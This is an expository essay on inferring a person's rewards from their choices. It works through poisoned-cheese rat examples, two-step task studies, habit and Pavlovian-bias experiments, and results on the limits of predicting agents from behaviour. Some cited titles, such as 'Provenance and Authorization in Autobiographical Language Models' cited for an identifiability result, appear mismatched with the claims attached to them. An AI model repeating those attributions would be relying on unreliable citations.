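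In the second, the user chooses noisily, with a known slope, based on their current estimates of how good each genre is. These estimates improve fast enough that their total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. The observer can recover the rewards themselves by counting choices and inverting the softmax rule. Suppose the slope is 1, and over many evenings the user picks thrillers 60% of the time, dramas 30% and comedies 10%. If the three rewards must add up to 0, they are about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Mistakes from the early evenings stay in the count but matter less and less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of the observer's estimates shrinks, and conjecture a similar guarantee for the observer's predictions of the user's choices.

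Cached values fit the second model quite well. If the poisoned rat keeps pressing and eating, with a learning rate of 0.2, its cached value is wrong by 2 at first, then by 1.6, then by 1.28. These errors never add up to more than 10, so they hardly matter over thousands of choices. The model fits the other sources of error badly. A value-free habit strengthens with repetition whether or not the outcome is good. The simulated pigeon with a strong Pavlovian urge keeps pecking more than half the time, however many meals it loses, so an observer can't remove the error by waiting for it to finish learning.

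### People who fall short by a known amount

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model how people choose. They observe several people (the demonstrators) who share one reward function, and set an upper limit on how much reward each person loses compared with the best policy. They keep every reward function consistent with all the limits.

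Two rats illustrate the method, if we leave aside how Kim and colleagues fix the units. The first rat presses for poisoned cheese 77% of the time, and we assume that it loses at most 0.8 per choice on average. If the cheese is bad, the rat loses reward on the 77% of occasions when it presses, and if the cheese is good, it loses reward on the other 23%. The reward for pressing must therefore lie between about −1.04 and 3.5. The second rat relies entirely on planning and presses 5% of the time. We assume that it loses at most 0.1 per choice on average, so its reward for pressing must lie between about −2.1 and 0.1. Only rewards between −1.04 and 0.1 satisfy both limits, so the cheese is probably bad, and at best barely worth having.

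Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of surviving reward functions, and they give conditions under which it shrinks the set. They also bound how far the truly best policy can be from optimal under the surviving reward functions. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly optimally and the declared limits are tight. Another doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal, as long as each seriously wrong reward function is excluded by some demonstrator's limit. They construct cases in which their method recovers the right set, while a standard noisy-rationality method that allows for people's different skill levels remains wrong by a fixed amount. The standard method tends to give a high reward to whatever people do often, whether or not it is good for them. Their experiments in a simulated grid and in fine-tuning a language model agree with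 the theory.

All of these guarantees require the declared limits to be true. If we declare that the first rat loses at most 0.5 per choice, its range becomes −0.65 to 2.2. This excludes the true reward of −1, and adding the second rat's data can't restore it. The limits are easy to set for operators of a robot arm because we can test their skill. To set one for a person eating crisps on the sofa in the evening, we would have to say how much worse off the crisps make them, which is most of what we wanted to find out.

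None of these methods has separate parts for Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed control. Evans and colleagues give the agent a single planner with distorted discounting. Shah and colleagues' network could in principle imitate all three controllers, but its parts are not labelled as habit or reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a person whose errors fade, and Kim and colleagues describe only the size of the errors.

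### The poisoned cheese, run backwards

Suppose, then, that an observer does build the controllers into the planner. We can test how much this helps on the poisoned rat, starting with the habitual and goal-directed controllers. The observer knows that the two controllers' values combine in a weighted average, that the slope is 3 and that the cached value of pressing is +1. The observer doesn't know the mixture weight $w$ or the reward $r$ of poisoned cheese. From pressing on 77% of occasions, the observer works out that the net value of pressing is 0.4. This gives

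$$w\,r + (1-w) \times 1 = 0.4 \qquad\text{or}\qquad w(1-r) = 0.6$$

One equation can't fix both unknowns, and each row of this table fits the behaviour exactly.

| Mixture weight, $w$ | Reward of poisoned cheese, $r$ | What the rat is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 | Hates the cheese and presses out of habit |
| 0.6 | 0 | Doesn't care about the cheese and presses out of habit |
| 1 | 0.4 | Has no habit and quite likes the cheese |

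Testing more rats of the same kind would only make the 0.6 more precise. But since $w$ can't be more than 1, $r$ can't be more than 0.4. The noisy-rationality estimate equals this upper limit, because an observer who ignores a habit left over from when the food was good attributes the habit's effect to the food's current reward.

The observer can do better by watching the rat learn. If the experimenter lets the bad cheese come out, the pressing rate falls from 77% to 59% and then 42%, as before. These rates correspond to net values of 0.40, 0.12 and −0.10. The second drop in net value is 0.8 times the first, so the learning rate is 0.2. The first drop, 0.28, is the learning rate times $(1-w)(1-r)$, so $(1-w)(1-r)$ is 1.4. Adding the 0.6 from before gives $1-r = 2$. The reward is therefore −1 and the mixture weight is 0.3, which are the true values.

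This is the best case for the view that a model of the person can reveal the reward. The observer first inferred a reward with the wrong sign, then corrected it by including habit in the model and watching the habit fade. But the result is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the observer measured the last rate as 45% instead of 42%, the inferred reward would be about −0.45, and measuring a single such rate to within three percentage points takes about a thousand rats. The method also assumes that the habit is a cached value, and would give a meaningless answer for a value-free habit.

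Adding the third controller causes a problem that no amount of data of this kind can solve. Suppose the sight of the lever triggers approach, and model this as a bias $b$ that is added to the exponent for pressing. For a rat that otherwise only plans,

$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{e^{3r+b}}{e^{3r+b}+1} = \frac{e^{3(r+b/3)}}{e^{3(r+b/3)}+1}$$

The bias affects the choice exactly as an extra reward of $b/3$ for approaching would. A rat with no habit that hates the cheese ($r=-1$) but has a bias of 4.2 presses 77% of the time, the same as the rat with the habit. If the bias can also be negative, there is no upper limit on the reward either. A rat that enjoys the cheese as much as ever ($r=1$) but has a bias of −1.8 would also press 77% of the time.

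Watching the rat learn no longer helps, because the bias shifts every net value by the same amount and leaves the drops between them unchanged. From the whole learning curve, an observer can work out only the sum $r + b/3$. Separating $r$ from $b$ requires other evidence about one of them, such as a separate test of how much the rat likes the cheese.

The model does suggest one difference between a bias and a reward, which is that a planner will act now to get a reward later. Suppose the lever is behind a door. If approaching the lever is rewarding in itself, by 1.4 in our example, pressing is worth +0.4 overall and the rat has a reason to open the door. If the 1.4 is only a bias, a rat that goes in will eat poisoned cheese about three times out of four, and a rat that foresees this should stay outside. People sometimes behave like the second rat, as when someone who can't resist crisps doesn't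 buy any. But the door would itself become a sign of cheese, so the rat may also have a bias towards approaching the door.

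## The evidence on whether humans have three separate controllers

The observer in the last section could correct for the rat's habit only by assuming that the rat had one, that it was a cached value, and that it combined with planning in a fixed proportion. Anyone who wants to infer a person's reward this way, or to follow a person's plans and disregard their habits and urges, has to make similar assumptions about people. If human choices don't come from separate controllers, there may be no goal-directed controller whose preferences we could trust. The clearest evidence for the division comes from rats with damaged or inactivated brain areas. Researchers can't do those experiments on healthy people, so they mostly use computer games in which the controllers should make different choices.

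### The two-step task

The best known of these games is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. It works like the first version of Kool and colleagues' spaceship game, but with symbols in place of ships and coloured screens in place of planets. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. After choosing A or B, a volunteer chooses between two more symbols on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the volunteer has to keep learning.

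As with the spaceships, planning and cached values lead to different choices after a rare transition. Suppose the volunteer chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. For simplicity, we give each screen a single value, start every value at 0.5 and use a learning rate of 0.5. The win raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75. For a planner, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the planner should switch to B. But the cached value of A has also risen to 0.75, because A came before a win, while the cached value of B is still 0.5, so a volunteer who relies on cached values should choose A again.

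The table gives the chance of repeating A after each kind of trial, calculated using a softmax with a slope of 5. In the mixture, planning has a weight of 0.39.

| Last trial | Planning only | Cached values only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | 62% | 78% | 72% |
| Rare screen, win | 38% | 78% | 64% |
| Usual screen, no win | 38% | 22% | 28% |
| Rare screen, no win | 62% | 22% | 36% |

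Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 trials each. On average, their choices looked like the last column. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as cached values predict, but the effect was smaller after a rare transition, as we would expect if they also planned. The median mixture weight was 0.39, and half of the people were between 0.29 and 0.59. People also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not they had won, which value-free habits would predict but neither algorithm does.

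The evidence for a mixture was stronger for the group than for individuals. The effect of winning was reliable in 14 of the 17 people and the sign of planning in 10, but only seven people showed both. Daw and colleagues found that the mixture fitted significantly better than cached values alone for five people. The estimated weight also depended on the statistical method, and averaged 0.51 when they refitted the same choices with a method that suited the brain data better. Inferring rewards from choices requires a fairly precise estimate of this weight. For the poisoned rat that presses 77% of the time, a weight of 0.39 implies a reward of about −0.54 for the cheese, and a weight of 0.51 implies about −0.18.

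While the volunteers played, a scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Daw and colleagues looked at the ventral striatum, where activity tends to follow prediction errors. If a separate habitual controller produced these signals, they should not depend on the 70% and 30% transition probabilities, even in people whose choices did. Instead, the signals reflected both cached values and planning. Planning had a stronger influence on the signals in people whose choices relied on it more, although this relationship explained only about 28% of the variation between people. Daw and colleagues concluded that the result challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner, and suggested that the brain integrates the two kinds of calculation.

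Other researchers have since argued that flaws in the analysis probably produced this mixed signal. With a different analysis, they found no sign of prediction errors from cached values in the region. This weakens the evidence that the two calculations are integrated, and also the evidence that the human brain computes cached values at all.

### Whether the game measures habit

Psychologists defined habits by outcome devaluation long before anyone used the two-step task. The mixture weight is informative about habit only if people with low weights also keep working for rewards that have lost their value. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*.

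Ninety people recruited online played two versions of the game at once, one for gold coins and one for silver, with each choice costing one cent. After 200 trials, the experimenters told them that one of the containers was full, so coins of that colour would no longer earn them anything. The players then had 20 more chances to choose, without seeing the results. A player who kept paying a cent to try for worthless coins counted as habitual.

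Players who had shown more planning in the game were better at stopping once a reward was devalued. In the fitted model, a player one standard deviation above average in sensitivity to devaluation repeated a winning choice about 88% of the time after a usual transition and 83% after a rare one. For a player one standard deviation below average, the figures are about 84% and 85%, which show no sign of planning. The difference between the two players is small but statistically clear (p = 0.003), and Gillan and colleagues found the same link in a second experiment with 95 new people.

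The effect of winning, which is meant to measure cached values, had no detectable link with devaluation (p = 0.945). So the game seems to measure something about goal-directed control, but its measure of model-free learning does not predict habit as psychologists define it. One explanation is that people keep responding for a devalued reward because they don't plan, rather than because their cached values are unusually strong. Gillan and colleagues point out that a devaluation test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak planning. Another explanation, which Miller and colleagues argue for, is that habits don't depend on cached values.

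### Volunteers who misunderstand the game

A stronger challenge is that many volunteers may have been planning all along, but with a mistaken idea of how the game worked. In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe how they designed a two-step task to study habits and unexpectedly found that winning sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice. Neither algorithm could explain this, and they concluded that their volunteers had misunderstood the game.

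They therefore replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story. In one version, the volunteers were musicians who flew on magic carpets to two mountains, where genies might pay them for a song, and the story explained why a carpet sometimes ended up at the wrong mountain. The chances and payoffs worked as in the original. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported preliminary results on a poster, also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, and compared them with earlier data.

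| Version of the game | People | Median weight on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Original study by Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 |
| Repeat of the original by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpet story | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 24 | 0.79 |

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) concluded in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that simple model-free learning has little, if any, influence on people's choices when they receive detailed instructions.

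The weights with the story were still below 1, but a planner with a wrong model of the game can also look like a mixture. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with a learning rate of 0.8 after usual transitions and 0.2 after rare ones, as people might have if they regarded rare transitions as flukes. In the earlier example, a win on the usual screen now raises its value from 0.5 to 0.9, and a win on the rare screen raises its value only to 0.6. This planner repeats A 69% of the time after a usual win and 45% after a rare one. If we give the two kinds of transition equal weight, the average is 57% after a win and 43% after no win. Both averages would be 50% for a planner with one learning rate. The 14-point difference looks like the effect of a cached value, though this planner has none. Another simulated planner wrongly believed that choosing one of the first symbols halved the chance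 of winning later. The standard analysis classified this planner as a mixture too.

The spaceship data gave some evidence that real people were doing something like this. The first screen could show different pictures that had the same meaning. If people had relied on cached values, which belong to the picture that came before the reward, a win should have had less effect when the next trial showed a different picture. But wins had a similar effect whether or not the picture changed, which suggests that people were using the meaning of the pictures and had drawn a wrong conclusion about the game.

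Model-free players can also look like planners. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed this by simulation in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, and *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) found the same for some modified versions of the game. This can happen, for example, if the pink screen reliably gives more wins than the blue one. A player who relies on cached values soon learns to prefer A, which usually leads to pink. Most wins on a usual screen and most losses on a rare screen will then follow a choice of A, and the player will repeat A because it is generally good. Wins on a rare screen and losses on a usual screen will mostly follow a choice of B, and the player will switch. The standard analysis takes this pattern as a sign of planning.

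Later work has only partly supported Hare and Feher da Silva's conclusion. Researchers in Madrid gave the magic carpet story to 59 students and again found a mixture. Excluding students who failed a question about the rules made little difference. The Madrid students differed from the original volunteers mainly in planning less, and the effect of winning was not significantly larger. For another group of 59, each symbol stayed in the same place on the screen and so always went with the same key. Winning then had a somewhat larger effect, as expected if people were learning links between symbols and movements, but the estimated mixture weight hardly changed.

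Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) had people play a version of the game before and after explaining its structure. Without the explanation, most people repeated choices that had been rewarded, and only a minority learned to plan from experience. The explanation made planning much more common. This fits Hare and Feher da Silva's view that instructions matter a great deal. But someone who hasn't discovered the transitions is hard to describe as planning with a muddled model of them. They may just be learning which choices are rewarded.

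People also plan more when planning is useful. In the version of the game used in *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025), trials could start from either of two screens that led to the same places. A cached value learned on one starting screen doesn't help on the other, but a planner can use every reward from either. People whose starting screens alternated more often became more model-based. Anyone defending the muddled-planner account would need to explain why alternation should clear up people's misunderstandings.

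These experiments give strong evidence that people can plan, and weaker evidence that the rest of their behaviour comes from cached values. This matters for inferring rewards, because an observer has to correct for a habit and a false belief in different ways. If someone avoids a symbol because they think it is unlucky, the observer has to work out what they believe about the game, and knowing how often the symbol was rewarded in the past won't be enough. False beliefs are easier than habits to reconcile with the view that one reward lies behind all the controllers, because a person who plans with false beliefs can still pursue a single reward function consistently.

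### Trying to create habits with practice

In rats, extensive training on one action and one food usually makes the action insensitive to devaluation. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, a review by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, cites a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues as showing the same in people. One group pressed buttons for snacks on a single day, and another over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

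The finding that long training makes people's behaviour habitual has been hard to repeat. In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits this way. They used several kinds of devaluation test, in which people either worked for rewards or avoided something unpleasant. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the attempts.

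Pool and colleagues then ran a larger test in four laboratories, with a plan registered in advance, for *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022). They also found no overall effect of the amount of training. People who reported little stress seemed to become more habitual with practice, while people who reported a lot seemed habitual from the start. If this is right, averaging everyone together could hide a real effect. But they found the pattern by searching the data after the main test had found no effect, so it needs testing on new people.

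People do seem to form habits, since most of us have typed an old password or driven past a turning we meant to take. A few days of pressing buttons in an experiment may be little practice compared with years of driving. Volunteers also know that they are in an experiment, and telling them "this coin is now worthless" draws their attention to the change in value that a habit would ignore. The snack experiments may instead overstate habit, since some people may still want the food, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect.

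Time pressure may reveal habits that these tests miss. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained people to press particular keys for particular symbols, and then changed which keys went with some of the symbols. When people had enough time, they pressed the new keys. When they had to respond very quickly, those who had practised for several days often pressed the old ones. The old response had therefore persisted, but people could override it if they had time.

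This supports a habitual controller in the limited sense that practice leaves people with a fast response that can differ from the one they would choose on reflection. But these experiments trained a response to a symbol, so they don't show that people store any estimate of reward with the response, or that the response would survive for long once people had time to think. An observer might learn more about the person on the sofa from whether they stop when someone asks "do you want those?" than from how many crisps they have eaten over the years.

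### Holding back to win

The best evidence for Pavlovian control in people comes from games in which approaching is the wrong response to a promising signal. *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip et al., 2012) used one such game. On each trial, a volunteer sees one of four pictures and either presses a button or does nothing. Two pictures offer a chance to win money, and the other two threaten a loss. In each pair, the correct response is to press for one picture and do nothing for the other. Volunteers learn the correct responses by trial and error, and a correct response has a good result only 80% of the time.

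The volunteers were much better at learning to press for a win than at learning to hold back for one, and much better at learning to hold back to avoid a loss than at learning to press to avoid one. Like the pigeons that pecked away their grain, they found it hard not to act when they could win a reward. If people only learned what each action earns, the four pictures should have been about equally hard, because a correct response raises the chance of a good result from 20% to 80% in every case.

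Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared several models of the choices. Their preferred one gives pressing a score with three parts:

$$W(\text{press}) = Q(\text{press}) + b + k\,v$$

Here $Q$ is the learned value of pressing, $b$ is a general tendency to press, $v$ is the predicted reward for the picture and $k$ is the strength of the Pavlovian influence. The score for holding back is only its learned value. $v$ is positive for pictures that offer a win, which makes people more likely to press, and negative for pictures that threaten a loss, which makes them less likely to press.

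An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the correct response has a learned value 0.6 higher than the wrong one for every picture. Suppose also that $b$ is 0.1, $kv$ is +0.4 or −0.4, and the softmax slope is 3.

| Picture | Advantage of the correct response | Chance of responding correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 96% |
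| Hold back to avoid a loss | 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 94% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 71% |
| Hold back to win | 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 57% |

A player with these numbers would have learned the right response to all four pictures but would still get one of them wrong 43% of the time.

This is a cleaner separation than the two-step task offers, because the experimenter knows what each response earns and can see people fall short in a predictable direction. But the shortfall may not come from a bias in choosing. People might instead learn more easily that a reward came from acting than from not acting, which would bias the learned values themselves, with no urge added at the moment of choice. Both explanations predict trouble with holding back to win, and telling them apart takes detailed modelling of how people learn.

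Moutoussis and colleagues (2018) gave a go/no-go game of this kind to a large group of adolescents and young adults and tested many of them again months later. *Change, stability, and instability in the Pavlovian guidance of behaviour from adolescence to young adulthood* reports that the strength of a person's Pavlovian bias was only weakly stable over time. An observer therefore could not measure someone's bias once in a laboratory and subtract it from their choices for the rest of the year.

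### Whether cues ignore what a reward is worth

A Pavlovian controller might also affect which reward people work for. In rats, a sound previously paired with a particular food makes them press a lever harder for that food, even if they learned about the sound and the lever separately. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. If the effect persists once the food is worthless to the animal, the cue must influence behaviour regardless of what the animal now wants. Earlier experiments on people gave conflicting results on this. In one, people who had eaten their fill of a snack still worked for it when they saw its symbol.

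Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-scanning study whose plan passed peer review before they collected data. Their 41 volunteers acted as stockbrokers and learned which of three currencies went with each of three geometric figures, and separately which button earned each currency. When a figure later appeared on screen, people pressed the button that earned its currency more, although the figure had no effect on their profits. The experimenters then announced that a financial crisis had made one currency worthless.

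People almost stopped working for it. During a neutral figure, their presses of its button fell from about 10 before the announcement to about one. The matching figure no longer made them press significantly more than the neutral one did, while the other two figures had as strong an effect as before. Eder and colleagues had expected more activity in a brain region involved in effortful control, because they thought people would have to suppress the urge to press. Activity there fell instead, so they found no sign that people were holding back an active urge.

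Eder and colleagues take this as a challenge to a strict division between controllers, since a process insensitive to the value of rewards should have kept responding to the figure. The conclusion applies best when a reward loses all its value at once and everyone knows it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a drink that people had learned to work for became disgusting. The cue stopped working if people had to drink it straight after the test, but kept working if they could drink it later. Being full of crisps is a much milder change than a currency becoming worthless, and people may not bother to resist a cue when following it does them little harm.

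These transfer effects and the bias in the go/no-go game probably come from different processes. A cue can make an animal work harder for the particular reward it predicts or for rewards in general, and damage to different parts of the rat's amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, abolishes each effect separately. O'Doherty and colleagues say that some Pavlovian responses are more sensitive than others to an outcome's current value, which fits the rats that gnawed the brine lever as soon as they needed salt. Pavlovian control may therefore involve several processes, some of which rely on predictions of particular outcomes, much as planning does.

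### Whether the controllers' values simply add up

Most models of the two-step task, like the poisoned cheese calculation, combine planned and cached values with weights that stay the same from one choice to the next. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, checked this with four sets of data from 553 people. They measured how much the controllers disagree by comparing the difference that each finds between A and B:

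$$\text{conflict} = \Big|\big(Q_{\text{planned}}(A) - Q_{\text{planned}}(B)\big) - \big(Q_{\text{cached}}(A) - Q_{\text{cached}}(B)\big)\Big|$$

In the example at the start of this section, a win on the usual screen gives |0.1 − 0.25| = 0.15, and a win on the rare screen gives |−0.1 − 0.25| = 0.35. If the weights are constant, the influence of planning should not depend on this number.

Lei and Solway found that planning had less influence on choice as conflict between the controllers grew. They had expected the opposite, since overriding an automatic response seems most worthwhile when the controllers favour different actions. The effect appeared in all four datasets when the controllers agreed on the better action, and in three when the controllers disagreed, though the fourth had few trials of this kind. In three of the four datasets, people also became more cautious and gathered more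 evidence before they chose.

The conflict measure may reflect something other than conflict, because in the original version of the task its correlation with the size of the difference between the two cached values is above 0.9. People may therefore plan less whenever one option has a much better record than the other, whether or not planning favours the same option. Lei and Solway could not separate these explanations, but both are inconsistent with constant weights.

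This would make it harder to work out rewards from choices. In the poisoned cheese example, the planned value of pressing is −1 and the cached value is +1, so the conflict is 2, far more than in any ordinary trial of the game. Suppose an observer finds that the planned value has a weight of 0.5 in ordinary choices, but the weight falls to 0.3 when the cheese goes bad. The rat then presses 77% of the time, and the observer, still using 0.5, infers a reward of −0.2 instead of −1. Nobody has shown that the effect extends to conflicts this large, but if it does, an observer who assumes a fixed weight would underestimate how bad the cheese is.

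### Whether two kinds of learning are enough

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that researchers wrongly assume that model-free and model-based learning each correspond to one process in the brain. They also object to equating this distinction with those between habit and planning, automatic and deliberate, or fast and slow. They accept that the distinction is useful in computer science, where it sorts algorithms by whether they use a model of the environment.

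Both kinds of learning also require a person to decide which features of the situation matter and what counts as a good result before they can cache the value of an action or plan with it. A volunteer who thinks the position of a symbol matters will learn something different from one who attends only to its shape, whichever algorithm they use. Other processes, such as memory of a recent trial, also affect choice. Someone who remembers that A was rewarded a moment ago may choose it again without using a value cached over many trials or a model of how the game works. An analysis that allows for only two controllers will attribute the effect of this memory to one of them.

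Planning whole sequences of actions can cause similar confusion. A volunteer may treat "choose A, then the left symbol" as a single action and repeat it because it was just rewarded, even if the reward followed a rare transition. This looks like a cached value for A, although the volunteer chose the sequence by considering where it leads. Experiments designed to distinguish action sequences from model-free learning have found signs of both in the same people.

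The successor representation is an algorithm that fits neither category. It stores, for each action, how often the agent can expect to reach each later situation, with later visits counting for less. If $M(a,s')$ is this number and rewards attach to situations, the value of an action is

$$Q(a) = \sum_{s'} M(a,s')\, r(s')$$

Suppose pressing a lever opens a door to a room with cheese, and $M$ for the cheese is 1. If the cheese becomes poisonous and its reward falls from 1 to −1, the value of pressing also falls from 1 to −1 immediately, without any search through future steps. A rat that computed values this way would pass a devaluation test and count as goal-directed. But if the cheese stays good and the experimenter moves it to another room, seeing the empty room without pressing the lever first doesn't change $M$. The rat would keep pressing as if the cheese were still there, and so would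 look habitual. In experiments with both kinds of change, people have adjusted better to new rewards than to new connections between places, as we would expect if they used something like this algorithm at least some of the time.

A defender of the usual division can reply that the rat experiments never relied on the two-step task. Damage to two different parts of the striatum has opposite effects on sensitivity to devaluation, and this needs an explanation regardless of which algorithms the two parts use. Collins and Cockburn can accept this. They object to inferring two complete controllers, each with its own way of valuing things, from two brain regions or two patterns of choice in a game.

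Muehlhauser's proposal to trust only the goal-directed controller depends on that step. An agent that uses a successor representation stores predictions, like a habitual controller, and applies its current rewards to them, like a planner. We can't keep its plans and discard its habits, because the same stored predictions produce both. We can still ask which of its predictions are out of date, which in this algorithm is a separate question from what the agent finds rewarding.

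## Whether experiments, brain data or people's own judgement can single out a reward

When the rat presses for poisoned cheese 77% of the time, an observer has one equation, $w(1-r)=0.6$, with two unknowns, the mixture weight $w$ and the reward $r$ of the cheese. Watching the habit fade gave the observer a second equation, but only because the habit was a cached value. This method also could not separate a Pavlovian bias from a reward. For other evidence, the observer could run a different experiment, look at brain data or, with people, ask them what they judge to be rewarding.

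### Offering the cheese on a plate

After a devaluation test, experimenters often run a consumption test, in which they give the animals the food itself and measure how much they eat. They usually do this to check that the food has lost its value, but it could also settle the cheese example. Suppose the rat has no habit of eating from a plate and no special pull towards one, so that only the present reward of the cheese affects whether it eats. With the same softmax slope of 3, rats that press equally often would then eat at very different rates.

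| Reward of poisoned cheese, $r$ | Mixture weight, $w$ | Presses the lever | Eats from the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3 | 77% | 5% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 77% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 77% | 77% |

The plate would also reveal a bias against approaching the lever. A rat that has this bias but enjoys the cheese as much as ever might press the lever 77% of the time and eat from the plate 95% of the time.

Another kind of experiment changes the mixture weight by hurrying the animal or, with people, by giving them digits to remember while they choose. Suppose the hurried rat presses 92% of the time, which corresponds to a net value of 0.8. Its new weight, $w'$, satisfies $w'(1-r)=0.2$. This gives the observer one more equation but also one more unknown. The data fit a rat that hates the cheese if its weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1, and they also fit a rat that doesn't care about the cheese if its weight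 fell from 0.6 to 0.2.

To get further, the observer has to know how much the weight fell. If tests with foods of known value have shown that hurrying lowers the weight by 0.2, subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.2(1-r)=0.4$, so $r$ is −1. A constant Pavlovian bias would raise both net values equally and cancel out, so this method would still work, unlike watching the habit fade. But built-in responses may well gain influence when the animal is in a hurry, and the observer would then think the cheese worse than it is. The fall in the weight may also differ from one food to another, since Lei and Solway found that planning had less influence when the controllers disagreed more.

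Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds after all these tests, because a policy already includes what the rat does when it is offered a plate of food or is in a hurry. All the data fit a rat that likes pressing levers and likes leaving the food on a plate uneaten. The consumption test rules out this account only if we assume that eating reveals reward and lever pressing may not.

Few people would object to that assumption for a rat offered food on a plate, but it fails for the person on the sofa, because their eating is the behaviour in dispute. If we offer them more crisps and they eat them, we have only seen the same behaviour again. Likewise, giving a drug to someone with an addiction and watching them take it doesn't show that they like it.

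*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a similar case in children. A child can point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats from the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five and so get the two. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The researchers did not report how the children felt, but Sotala presumes they were not particularly happy. Almost everyone would agree that the children want more treats and can't help pointing at them. But a child who simply loves pointing at full trays would do the same, and more rounds of pointing would not rule out that explanation.

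### What behaviour in one setting fixes about another

Experiments help an observer who has only watched. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this with two possible worlds that produce the same record of behaviour, although the person would want a different action in each. For example, the rats in the top and bottom rows of the table both press 77% of the time, but we should take the cheese away from one and leave it for the other. Any method that uses only the record chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of choosing the two right actions add up to at most 1, so in one of the worlds the method is right at most half the time. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, but an intervention, a reliable statement of preference or a justified restriction on the possible worlds can.

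Everyday observers rarely know a person's complete policy. They see behaviour in some settings and want to predict it in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far the observed behaviour determines behaviour in new settings. They write about AI systems, but their results apply to any agent that has a model of the world and does what the model implies is best.

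Their example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how often two treatments work. Blood pressure affects the results, and two in five patients naturally have a particular level. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking another drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The table shows how many patients in five each treatment helps, under two models that the AI might have learned.

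| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 patients who naturally have that level | 1 | 2 |
| The other 3 patients, without the drug | 1 | 1 |
| All 5 with the drug, first model | 1 | 4 |
| All 5 with the drug, second model | 4 | 2 |

Both models fit everything the AI has seen, but the AI should choose treatment B under the first and treatment A under the second. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has. By the AI's own estimate, the advantage of B over A could be anything from −0.4 to +0.8, where 1 would mean that B helps everyone and A helps nobody. Watching the AI in more settings can narrow this range until it rules out one of the treatments. If the AI knows that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

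These results assume the AI's reward is known. When Bellot and colleagues drop that assumption, they find that observation implies nothing about the AI's choice in the new setting unless something links its real reward to the one the observer can measure. Suppose the AI's private measure of health is good in at least 90% of the cases where a patient's test result is good. The range for B's advantage is then −0.64 to +0.82, which is wider than before but still informative. For the rat, the assumption that eating reveals reward provides the link. Without such a link, the plate would be no more informative than the lever.

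Conversely, *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how an observer can work out an agent's beliefs if its reward is known. In its example, an agent chooses between two treatments, one of which works if a hidden variable is 1 and the other if it is 0. The experimenter gradually changes the probability that the variable is 1. If the agent switches treatments when the probability is 0.25, it must think that the treatment for 1 is three times as effective as the other when each is the right one, since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. But this assumes that the agent cares only about cures. An agent that thought the treatments equally effective, but cared three times as much about cures with the treatment for 1, would switch at the same point.

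### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show how beliefs and wants can combine in this way, and why looking inside a person might separate them. Alice, playing against Bob, holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, so that both show their cards, or fold and give up the hand.

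Alice may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win a large pot.

| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Calls | Folds |
| She wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out that Alice's call in a poker game rules out two of the four combinations of what she might expect and what she might want, but we cannot tell from it what she expects or what she wants.

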